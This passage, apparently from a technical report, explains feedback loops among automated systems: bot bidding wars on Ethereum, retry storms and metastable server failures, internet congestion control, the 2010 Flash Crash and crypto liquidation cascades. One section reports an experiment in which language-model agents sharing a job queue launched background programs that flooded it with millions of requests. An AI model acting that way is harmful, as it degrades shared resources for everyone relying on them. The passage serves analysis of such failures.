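Bots can also avoid a costly war by taking turns. Daian and colleagues model a contest between two bots for a $1 prize. The contest ends when a miner finds the next block, which takes a random amount of time, averaging 15 seconds. Each bot sees the other's bids after a short delay and must wait briefly between its own bids. The loser pays a fee.

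In the cooperative strategy, the bots raise alternately at agreed times, each by the smallest allowed amount. The highest bid when the block arrives wins. If one bot raises too early or by too much, the other immediately bids so high that winning brings no profit. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. The bots don't need to exchange messages, because each can see the other's bids.

Cheating is profitable only if the block arrives before the other bot can respond. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, as Daian and colleagues estimated for Ethereum, the chance of that is about 0.7 percent. With a delay of three seconds, it would be 18 percent. Fast reactions therefore make the threat of retaliation more effective, although they also make a war escalate sooner. In the model, restraint lasts only if, at every turn, the bot whose turn it isn't can expect to earn at least as much by waiting as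 by cheating. Daian and colleagues show that this condition holds with their estimated delay and turns of 0.4 seconds. It fails with a delay of three seconds and turns of two seconds, and the restraint breaks down.

Daian and colleagues see the shift toward raises of 12.5 and 15 percent as a move toward cooperation, though they don't claim that the bots followed this exact strategy. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a bot with no interest in cooperation would also choose small raises to avoid paying more than it must to get ahead. The timing of the bids would be better evidence, because a cooperating bot waits for its turn even when it could bid sooner.

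### What a bidder could have noticed

The increments in the November 2018 contest were extremely regular. Bot 2's first and last raises were both exactly 15 percent, and both bots averaged 15 percent over more than 40 bids each. This regularity is good evidence that a program is bidding, but it doesn't show that the program is reacting to its rival. Daian and colleagues also saw "blind raising", in which a bot raises on a fixed schedule and ignores the other bidder.

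Bot 2 may have been following a schedule. It offered 133.76 gwei about 0.65 seconds after bot 1 had offered 134.02, and a bot that had taken account of the higher offer would have beaten it. If both bots were following schedules, neither was reacting to the other, and both were raising their bids because of the same prize. Bot 1 could have tested this by pausing, as profnath could have by skipping an update, but the block might have arrived during the pause and bot 1 might have lost the prize.

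Reply times are better evidence of automation. Bot 1 answered bot 2's offer of 28.75 gwei within 55 milliseconds, whereas people need roughly 200 milliseconds just to respond to a flash of light. Slower replies can also be evidence when the pattern repeats all night. In the 2005 search data, whenever Kaiser Permanente's ad took first place for "arthritis" on Google, a knee-pain site was back on top by the next check, seven minutes later. Kaiser took between 14 minutes and 16 hours to regain first place. Edelman and Ostrovsky concluded that the knee-pain site probably used a fast program, and that Kaiser used either a slow program or a person.

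A slow reply doesn't prove a person is involved, because many programs check the market only at set times. Zhang and Feng therefore looked for gaps between bids that were multiples of a fixed interval. They found none and doubted that autobidders explained all the cycles, although a program that acts at irregular times wouldn't produce such a pattern either.

*People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports that people hold back when they believe their competitor is an optimizing machine.

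A bidder can check the price against its own valuation without knowing anything about its rival. Bot 1 would have broken even at about 7,000 gwei, and only its last recorded bid was above that, so the check would have prevented a loss but preserved almost no profit. A limit at half the value would have stopped bot 1 about five raises earlier. On Overture, even the stricter limit would only have lowered the peaks of the sawtooth.

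### Sealed bids and what they hide

Edelman and Ostrovsky considered limiting advertisers to a few bid changes a day. They expected this to slow the cycles but not end them, and warned that it could delay responses to real market changes or make collusion easier.

Sealed bids are a more thorough remedy. If each bidder submits one offer that the others can't see, there can be no bidding war within the auction. However, Daian and colleagues show that two bots competing this way for a $1 prize would each bid just under $1, which would hand nearly all the profit to the miner. The bots keep more of it in an open auction if they restrain their bidding.

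In 2021, a group called Flashbots gave Ethereum's bots an alternative to open bidding by opening a private channel to miners. Rivals could not see bids sent this way, and losing bids cost nothing because they stayed out of the block. Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake in September 2022, and blocks now have fixed slots 12 seconds apart. Daian and colleagues had expected sealed bids to become the norm under such a system, since everyone would know when each auction ends. But open bidding continued among the specialist firms that assembled most blocks in 2025. These firms bid for the right to assemble each block, and they could see the leading bid and raise their own until the slot ended.

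Search advertising has also become less transparent to bidders. Google's software can now set a separate bid for every search. Advertisers can't see each other's bids, although Google reports how often a rival's ad appeared above theirs. With only that information, an advertiser can't match a competitor's bids cent by cent, but it also can't measure the competitor's increments or reply times.

A loop can still form from one sealed auction to the next if two programs both raise their bids after a loss. Each program sees its own results and perhaps the winning price, but that price could also be rising because the prizes have become more valuable. Pausing is a slower test here, because an agent would have to hold its bid steady for several auctions, and probably lose some of them, to distinguish a rival's response from ordinary variation.

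## Retry storms in computer networks

In a retry storm, many programs overload a server by repeating requests that it was too slow to answer. Each program's repeated requests slow the server down for all of them, so a storm can develop even if the programs aren't competing and have no information about each other. In a bidding war, by contrast, each program raises its bid because a rival raised its own.

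A program that sends a request to a server usually sets a timeout, the longest it will wait for an answer. If no answer arrives in that time, it often sends the request again. This retry helps if the first message got lost or if one machine out of many has failed, but it does harm if the server is slow because it is overloaded. Borrill (2026) points out in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* that the sender can't tell from silence alone whether the other side is slow or dead.

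### How an overload outlasts its trigger

A burst of requests creates a queue at the server. Clients (the programs sending the requests) time out while waiting for answers and send their requests again, which makes the queue longer. More requests then time out, including new ones that arrived after the burst.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its reliability handbook, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100 of them, which clients retry a second later on top of the next 10,100. The server then rejects 200, and 300 the second after that, so an initial excess of 1 percent grows every second.

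In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a small model in which an overload can continue even after demand returns to normal. The server can answer 35 requests per step, and clients send 30 new ones. Clients resend each unanswered request every four steps until they get an answer. The server keeps originals and retries in one queue and answers them in order of arrival. The backlog clears after what the paper calls a safe shock but grows without limit after an unsafe one.

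The table applies these rules to two example shocks, one lasting two steps and the other three. New requests rise to 80 per step during each shock, and messages are assumed to arrive instantly.

| Step | Queue after a two-step surge | Queue after a three-step surge | Retries sent in that step (three-step surge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 85 | 135 | 0 |
| 6 | 70 | 120 | 0 |
| 7 | 65 | 145 | 30 |
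| 10 | 50 | 190 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 420 | 30 |
| 30 | 0 | 900 | 60 |

The two-step surge leaves 90 requests waiting. The server can answer 105 in three steps, so no client waits long enough to retry, and the spare capacity of five requests per step clears the queue by step 20. The three-step surge leaves 135 waiting. That queue also shrinks at first, but in step 7 the clients resend 30 overdue requests, and the queue grows from then on.

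All of these retries are wasted, because the original request is always ahead of its copy in the queue. By step 30, about half of the server's answers go to requests it has already answered. Only 20 overdue requests are needed to start this process, since each produces a retry every four steps and together they use up the spare capacity of five per step. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also use 20 as their cutoff for too many pending requests.

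Clients in this model retry forever, but limiting retries doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that could answer 10 requests a second on average and normally received 9.5. Clients waited nine seconds for an answer before timing out and retried at most three times. After a surge to 20 requests a second that lasted 200 seconds, the server was still stuck 600 seconds later. The tipping point was a queue of about 100 requests, which takes the server about ten seconds to work through, slightly longer than the timeout.

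Reducing new requests to eight a second let the simulated server recover quickly, although it had handled 9.5 a second before the surge. In real systems the reduction may have to be much larger. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at any moment, the load has to drop to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

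### Metastable faults

Engineers call a lasting failure of this kind metastable. Borrill cites a 2022 study that examined 22 such failures at 11 organizations. The usual explanation has been that an overload sustains itself by creating extra work or reducing the system's capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this describes the symptoms and misses the cause, which they call a metastable fault, where components stabilize themselves individually but destabilize one another.

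Their definition of a metastable fault gives each component a number that measures its distance from a good state. The server's number is the count of queued requests beyond the 35 it can answer in a step, and the client side's is the count of pending requests above 20. Neither component's actions increase its own number, since answering requests shortens the queue and sending a retry doesn't create a new pending request. But retries lengthen the server's queue, and when the server answers a retry whose original it has already answered, the number of pending requests doesn't fall. The fault is a cycle in which each component can raise the next one's number, or keep it from falling, even when outside conditions are normal.

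Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a metastable failure requires such a fault. The fault alone isn't enough, because whether the components recover depends on the order in which they do their work. The overload account suggests turning requests away, whereas the newer account suggests answering original requests before retries. If the server in the table did this, the number of original requests waiting would fall by five per step, from 120 at step 6 to zero by step 30, with no change in capacity or demand. Without this reordering, the queue at step 30 is 900.

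Both accounts describe much the same loop for retry storms, but the newer one adds more in cases where the visible problem isn't overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform, where a manager program was meant to keep enough servers active. Each active server had to send it a regular signal, called a heartbeat. After some servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Sleep commands took effect faster than wake-up commands, so the replacements came online while too few servers were active and became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

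The paper's redesigned manager delays each sleep command until the pending wake-ups have taken effect. It works without information about why heartbeats are missing, so in principle one component can end a loop without identifying it. The evidence is a proof about a simplified model that assumes servers stop missing heartbeats as soon as enough of them are active.

### How layers multiply retries

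Large services consist of layers that call one another, and each layer may retry failed calls separately. In Google's example, a program in the user's browser calls a frontend, which calls a backend, which calls a database. If the three layers above the database each make up to four attempts, one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an engineering guide from Amazon Web Services, gives a case with five layers and three tries at each, which multiplies the load by 243.

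This multiplication would not be visible in any single layer's log. The browser program's log shows four attempts, which looks reasonable, and the backend's log would look the same whether the requests came from 16 users or from one. AWS therefore recommends retrying at only one layer for most operations that use few resources. The drawback is that a retry from the top layer repeats work that lower layers have already completed.

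### Cloudflare's missing label

On September 12, 2025, Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, had an outage of the dashboard that customers use to manage their settings. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a bug in the dashboard's code, which was meant to call a service once, and again only if a certain object had changed. The code created a new copy of that object at every update and treated each copy as a change, so it called the service many times while drawing a single page.

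Cloudflare released the faulty dashboard at 16:32 UTC. The overload began at 17:57, minutes after engineers had started to install a new version of the service. They added capacity, which restored most other functions by 18:17 but not the dashboard. A patch at 18:58 made things worse. They limited the rate of requests at 19:01. At 19:12 they removed the patch, and the dashboard recovered. Restarting the service had also made every open dashboard log in again at the same time, an effect engineers call a thundering herd.

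The engineers noticed the extra traffic immediately but found it hard to tell retries from new requests. Retries are a normal result of a failing service, so a flood of them would not have pointed to the dashboard. According to Cloudflare, a sustained flood of new requests would have made the loop easier to identify. Google describes a related case in which engineers mistake a rising retry rate for only a symptom of the outage when it is also making the outage worse.

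Cloudflare decided to label each dashboard request as new or retried, a simple example of a mark carried by a message. The service recovered before Cloudflare fixed the bug in the dashboard code.

### Amazon's server manager

The Amazon outage of October 20, 2025, followed the model more closely. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a fault late on October 19 cut off access to DynamoDB, a database that many Amazon systems depend on. One of these systems manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It holds a temporary lease on each server and has to check on the server every few minutes. Without the database, these checks failed and leases began to expire.

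Engineers restored the database at 2:25 AM Pacific time, and the manager started to renew its leases. It had so many to renew that each attempt timed out before finishing. The manager then queued another attempt, which added to the backlog. AWS says the manager had entered "congestive collapse" and could make no progress, although the original fault was gone.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 AM, after trying other measures, engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM the manager had renewed all its leases, three hours after the database had recovered. Comparing the number of attempts started with the number of leases completed would probably have revealed the problem early, since attempts kept rising while completed leases hardly increased. The comparison would not have identified the cause, because a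 broken database could produce the same figures.

A second problem that morning resembled the one at the gaming platform. Amazon's health checks tested new machines before their network connections were ready, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed, and the system repeatedly removed them from service and returned them. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic response that removed more capacity. The connection errors ended when engineers switched off that response at 9:36 AM. AWS plans to limit how much capacity the system can remove at once in such a case.

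### AI agents and a shared job queue

Agents built from language models can create similar traffic even if no one programs a retry rule. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

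Anthropic attributes the flood to how similar the agents were. Any one of them could gain by asking more often, but when all of them did, they filled the system with requests. As with the prices that matched to the penny, a common cause may explain this better than a feedback loop. Anthropic doesn't report whether agents asked more often after other agents' requests had crowded theirs out, which one would need to know to tell the two apart.

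An agent could have noticed from its own log that almost all of its requests were failing. But a background program keeps sending at the same rate unless the agent checks the results or has written a rule for slowing down. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on how to use the queue, though it expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' instructions, their motives and how cooperative the model is.

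### Congestion control on the internet

The internet had a congestion collapse in October 1986. Computers send data in small pieces called packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers were resending packets that were delayed rather than lost, which left less room for other traffic.

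Jacobson first improved the timer. The standard rule set the timeout at about twice the average round-trip time, which worked only up to about 30 percent of the network's capacity. As a network fills, round-trip times become longer and more variable. The new timer allowed for this variation, so a timeout became good evidence of a lost packet. On most routes, less than 1 percent of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a lost packet usually meant that a queue had overflowed. A sender could therefore infer congestion from its own losses.

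The sender's congestion window limits how many packets it may have in transit. After a timeout, the sender cuts the window to one packet, then doubles it each round trip until it reaches half its previous size (8 packets if the window was 16). From there, it adds about one packet after each full round trip without loss.

Jacobson justified the sharp cut with an equation. If L is the length of the current queue, N the normal amount of new traffic, and γ the fraction of the current queue that carries over, including the retries it causes, the length of the next queue is N + γL. When γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially, so γ acts as a loop gain. To stop the growth, senders must slow down at least as quickly as the queue grows, and repeated halving achieves this. Senders must increase their rate gently because a network fills easily and recovers slowly. Jacobson gave no full proof for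 this part of the rule.

To test the rule, Jacobson had four computers send files at the same time over a link too small for them. Without the rule, the computers resent about 4,000 packets, roughly one for every two packets of data, and a quarter of the link's capacity went to unnecessary copies. With it, they resent 89 of 8,281 packets, and the link carried useful data at nearly its full rate. Jacobson chose conditions that would cause congestion, but wrote that ordinary use at the time could produce similar ones.

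### Why it works without communication

The senders don't need to exchange messages because the congested link gives them all the same kind of signal. It drops packets when its queue is full, and the senders whose packets were dropped slow down. Existing networks already dropped packets this way, so nobody had to modify them. *Open Issues in Internet Congestion Control* (Papadimitriou et al., 2011) notes that the original algorithm doesn't require routers (the machines that forward packets) to keep any record of congestion.

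The sender also doesn't have to determine whether it is in a loop. Under Jacobson's rule, it slows down whether its own packets or another sender's filled the queue. Pausing to test for a loop would reveal little on a busy link, because one sender among thousands can pause without noticeably changing the loss rate. A sender that mistakes a damaged packet for congestion loses speed only for a while, and according to Jacobson, such mistakes matter little until losses reach about one packet per window, which is 12 to 15 percent for a window of eight.

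Packet loss is a late signal, however, because it appears only when a queue is already full. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes later methods, starting with TCP Vegas in 1994, that also use rising delay as a warning. The rule also doesn't guarantee fair shares. In Jacobson's test, two senders got 8 kilobytes a second and the other two got 4.5, because the receivers acknowledged packets differently.

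### When some senders don't slow down

The threat of being outbid by a rival can keep Ethereum bots from cheating. An internet sender can't make such a threat. It slows down when it loses packets, which leaves more room for a sender that ignores losses.

*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) reports a simulation in which three senders that follow the rule share a link with one that sends at a fixed rate. The fixed-rate sender's packets must then pass through a second link with only 9 percent of the shared link's capacity. All figures in the table are percentages of the shared link's capacity.

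| Fixed-rate sender transmits | Its data that arrives | Other senders' data that arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 52.6 | 8.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Beyond the second row, the fixed-rate sender gains nothing by transmitting faster. Its extra packets use up capacity on the shared link and then get lost at the narrow one. The other three senders keep slowing down until almost nothing useful gets through.

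Other senders do gain by ignoring the rule. Floyd warned that software makers might use more aggressive versions to advertise faster downloads, which would push competitors to do the same until the internet was permanently congested. A program can also gain while technically obeying the rule. If it opens four equal connections and one loses a packet, it halves only that connection's rate, so its total rate falls by an eighth instead of a half.

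In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Floyd and Fall (1999) concluded that routers must identify and restrict senders that don't slow down. They also simulated routers that give each sender an equal share of the link. This worked well against one fixed-rate sender, but with three fixed-rate senders and only one cooperative sender, the link still carried just 35 percent of the useful data it could have. Without equal shares, it carried 10 percent. Local recognition therefore works best when nearly all senders slow down or something in the network makes them.

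### Other remedies and their weaknesses

Backoff means waiting longer after each failed attempt, typically twice as long each time. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that it prevents the failure in their model, because the pauses eventually become long enough for the server to catch up. However, a client may still be waiting long after the server has recovered, so designers usually set a maximum wait. AWS warns that in a long outage, all clients end up retrying constantly at that maximum interval.

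Backoff also fails if clients wait for the same length of time. Suppose 1,000 clients fail together and each waits ten seconds. The server then receives 1,000 requests at once. If each client instead picks a random moment within those ten seconds, the server receives about 100 a second. This random delay, called jitter, spreads the requests out but doesn't reduce their number. It can also hide the pattern that would help an engineer find the cause. For scheduled jobs, AWS therefore gives each machine its own fixed delay, so that any overload recurs in a recognizable pattern.

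A retry budget limits the total number of retries a client can make. Google gives the example of allowing each process 60 retries a minute, after which failed requests aren't retried. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a default quota for programs that call AWS services, which shrinks with each retry and refills when requests succeed. This is a simple form of local recognition, because a client whose requests keep failing loses its ability to retry. But a budget for each client doesn't limit the number of clients, so if 10,000 processes each make 60 retries a minute, the server receives 10,000 retries a second. A retry budget also has no effect on a program that repeats its call as a new request, as Cloudflare's dashboard did.

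A software circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold, much as a trading halt stops trades in a market. This spares the server both new requests and retries, but it also blocks requests that would have succeeded. AWS cautions that the sudden switch between normal operation and no calls is hard to test and can add considerably to recovery time.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer original requests first, because this avoids the delay that backoff causes. For this to work, the server has to recognize retries, which Cloudflare's engineers could not easily do, and clients have to label their requests honestly. If the network loses an original request, its retry has to wait behind other clients' originals even though the server has never answered the request. Clients also have a reason to label retries as new to get faster service, and if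 many do so, the server again handles originals and retries in a single queue.

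## Trading cascades

In a financial market, a feedback loop can involve thousands of accounts at once. The best-studied case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. A joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the crash to an automated sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

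### The selling program of May 6, 2010

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's account. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Fast trading firms were among the first buyers. They rarely hold a position for long, so they soon began to resell, often to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

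Terrence Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange operator CME, told a Senate committee that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. This triggered an automatic five-second pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, while the program kept selling until about 2:51. By 3:08 the price was almost back to its earlier level.

Some individual shares had even larger price swings. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

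### Volume mistaken for demand

Large sellers often sell faster when trading volume rises. This is normally sensible, because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, so a sale of a given size moves the price less. The rule fails when the sale itself creates much of the volume. During the Flash Crash, volume rose each time one fast trader passed a contract to another, even though no lasting buyer had appeared. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that this "hot potato" trading made the selling program sell faster and probably pushed the price down further.

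This loop is stronger when each contract changes hands more often. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and each contract the program sells leads to m trades within the minute, counting the original sale. In the next minute, the program sells 9 percent of that total volume. Each contract it sells therefore leads it to sell 0.09 × m more, which is the loop gain.

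| Trades per contract sold (m) | Loop gain | Program's sales per minute once they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | never settle |

These numbers are illustrative. With ten trades per contract instead of one, the program sells nine times as fast to the same number of lasting buyers, although the gain is still below 1.

The program could not see who was trading. CME publishes prices and quantities but not identities, so a contract that passed through five fast traders looked the same as five separate purchases. But CME also publishes the buy and sell orders waiting at the ten nearest price levels. At 2:45:28 the program still had 40,000 contracts to sell, and there were buy orders for only about 1,000. A minimum price, or a rule that slowed the sale when buy orders ran low, would have weakened the loop.

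The program could also have tested for the loop by pausing, as profnath could have. If volume had then dropped by much more than the program's own share, that would have suggested that other traders were reselling its contracts to one another, though volume was also changing quickly for other reasons.

### What caused the crash

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the accounts on both sides. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up 34 percent of volume on the three days before the crash and 29 percent on the day itself.

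Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, although it changed for slower market makers. Shortly before the pause, however, these fast traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further.

Kyle concludes that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, though their later selling made it worse. Both findings are compatible with a feedback loop. A trading rule that does little harm on an ordinary day can amplify a fall when a much larger seller is reacting to the volume the rule generates. The statistical analysis can't determine how much their trading contributed, since prices and holdings affect each other, and Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim from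 it.

Other accounts give different causes. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund company never submitted orders that would trade immediately at the best available price, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the orders in the same sale were market orders, which do. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The type of order affects how much each sale moves the price, but a program that follows volume will speed up with either type.

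Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the joint report had not convinced everyone in the business. In 2016, Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade. The CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on May 6. Bart Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the sale began. The evidence for the volume loop is good, but it doesn't show how far the price would have fallen without the loop.

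### Events that trigger other events

Eisen could describe the booksellers' pricing with two multipliers, but that wouldn't work for the E-mini, which more than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. Researchers instead count events, such as price changes, and estimate how many were reactions to earlier events. Many use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use the same model for earthquakes and aftershocks.

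In its common form, the expected number of events per second at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news, and the sum runs over all earlier events, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each event raises the rate by nβ, and the increase then fades with memory time 1/β. If n is 0.7 and the memory time is ten seconds, an event adds 0.07 events per second at first and about 0.026 after ten seconds. In total, it directly triggers 0.7 later events on average.

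This total, n, is the branching ratio, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. Each of those triggers n more on average, so one outside event leads to an average of 1 + n + n² + n³ + … events, including itself. Multiplying this sum by n gives the same sum without its first term, so the sum equals 1/(1 − n) as long as n is below 1.

| Branching ratio n | Average total from one outside event | Chance that an outside event triggers nothing |
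|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |

If n stays below 1, every cascade eventually ends, and n is also the share of events triggered by other events. While n is above 1, activity grows exponentially. The branching ratio is therefore similar to the loop gain, except that it counts events instead of measuring the size of a disturbance. A short record can mislead, as the last column shows, because even at n = 0.9, two in five outside events trigger nothing, and a few large cascades raise the average cascade size to 10 events.

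### Rising, constant or mismeasured

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to 10- to 30-minute windows of changes in the E-mini's mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. The branching ratio was about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of automated trading.

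They also compared the flash crash with April 27, 2010, when prices fell by a similar amount after a cut to Greece's credit rating. The ratio stayed normal on April 27, but on May 6 it was already unusually high by 2:30 and reached 0.95 at 2:45, compared with an earlier average of 0.72. By the formula, the average total from one outside event had risen from 3.6 price changes to 20. This fits the idea that April's fall came mainly from news and May's from a loop. But the large sale can't explain the high ratio at 2:30, because it began at 2:32.

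Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the long-term rise in the branching ratio. They let the influence of each event fade much more slowly and fitted the model to two months of data at a time. The ratio then stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain the difference, they generated artificial data in which the ratio was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. On these data, the 2012 method wrongly gave a ratio below 1 that rose steadily, because a 30-minute window captures only the quick reactions. They reserved judgment on whether the ratio gave early warning of the flash crash.

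Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that the method had its own bias. They simulated events that never triggered one another but arrived at a rate that changed from time to time. The true n was 0, yet the fitted value came out close to 1, because a model with a constant outside rate can only fit the extra events in a busy period as reactions to earlier ones. Later studies that let the outside rate vary rejected the claim that markets sit at the threshold, according to a summary of the debate in *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024). *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) advises treating a fitted value of exactly 1 as a sign of a problem with the data or the model.

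The data feed can create false reactions too. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded US stocks quoted on more than a dozen exchanges. When the price moves up by a cent, one exchange's update often reaches the combined feed before another's. The feed then records two half-cent moves less than a millisecond apart, and the model counts the second as a reaction to the first. About half of the recorded changes in such stocks come from brief mismatches like this, and triggering within one second looks about three times as strong in the raw data as it really is.

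The opposite error is also possible. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated a calm process with n at 0.65, interrupted by a short runaway episode with n at 1.35. A model that assumed a constant n typically estimated it at 0.96. An estimate just below 1 may therefore come from a market that is always close to the threshold, from changing news, or from a brief runaway in an otherwise calm period.

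### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Researchers can measure a branching ratio more directly if they know the rules that link one event to the next. This is possible in part of the market for crypto perpetual futures, which let traders bet on a coin's price with mostly borrowed money. When losses use up most of a trader's collateral, the exchange automatically closes the position. If the trader bet on a rise, closing the position means selling, which lowers the price and may force the exchange to close other positions.

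On October 10, 2025, the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), citing the consultancy FTI, reports that more than $19 billion of cryptocurrency positions were forcibly closed within 24 hours, the most ever in a single day. Losses exhausted the insurance funds of several exchanges, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025). As a last resort, these exchanges turned to auto-deleveraging, which means closing winning traders' positions to stay solvent. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counted $2.047 billion of these closures that day on one of the exchanges, Hyperliquid, with three large waves inside a five-minute window.

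The exchange Hyperliquid publishes every forced trade. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses these records to calculate the branching ratio from two quantities: the effect of forced selling on the price, and the value of the positions that a given price fall forces the exchange to close. If $1 million of forced selling lowers the price by 0.01 percent, and each 1 percent fall forces $20 million of sales, the first million forces another $200,000. The branching ratio is then 0.2, and all the rounds of forced selling add up to only 1.25 times the original amount.

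The measured ratio was about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout the cascade, far below the threshold. After the crash began, 88 percent of the forced selling came within 30 minutes. Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed 63 percent of it without selling on the open market, which kept the ratio low when the pressure was greatest. Garcia Seuma attributes the severity to the size of the shock, the number of positions exposed to it and the withdrawal of other buyers. These results cover only one exchange, so selling elsewhere that pulled down Hyperliquid's prices would count as an outside shock, even if it was part of a loop between exchanges.

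When an exchange absorbs the sales this way, traders who own coins and have protected themselves by betting that the price will fall may lose that protection in the middle of a crash. *Autodeleveraging* reports that Hyperliquid later lost nearly half of its open interest, the total value of outstanding positions, while Binance, a larger exchange, recovered. It is unclear whether the forced closures drove customers away.

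### What one trader could learn in time

The first obstacle to detecting a loop early is the number of events a trader needs to observe. Sornette estimated that, at a branching ratio of 1.05, about 2,000 events must occur during a runaway episode to give a 50 percent chance of detecting it. In 2010 the E-mini averaged 350 mid-price changes per ten minutes, so 2,000 changes would take almost an hour, but the fall on May 6 lasted only 13 minutes. At the peak rate of 194 changes a second, 2,000 changes would take about ten seconds, but the crash was nearly over when the rate peaked.

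Strong episodes are easier to detect. By the same formula, a ratio of 1.5 requires only about 30 events, or less than a minute of ordinary trading. But this estimate assumes that the trader knows when the episode began and ended. When Sornette's method had to find these times itself, it placed the end within one memory time in 87 percent of simulations but the start, which a trader needs, in only 54 percent, because few events happen early on. Sornette tested the method on simulated data and a disease outbreak, not on markets.

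False alarms are the other obstacle. Filimonov and Sornette called the 2:30 reading abnormal because it was above the 95th percentile of their estimates. A trader who checks every five minutes gets 81 readings in a trading day of 6 hours and 45 minutes, and by definition about four of them will exceed such a threshold on a typical day. Comparing two days can't show how often the alarm would have been useful.

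A high ratio may also be normal for a particular market. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found a median ratio of 0.952 in calm periods and 0.956 in stressed ones, so a trader could not have used it to tell them apart. In crypto, Garcia Seuma found that the ratio before a crash did not predict the crash's timing or severity. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which covers the same seven crashes, found that the warning signs differed from crash to crash.

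A trader can use an unusual reading as a reason to slow down, but not as proof of a loop. The reading also doesn't show whether the trader's own orders are part of the problem. It is quicker to compare the trader's remaining sales with the buy orders still waiting, and that comparison would have been useful to the selling program on May 6 whatever was causing the fall.

### Many traders and similar AI models

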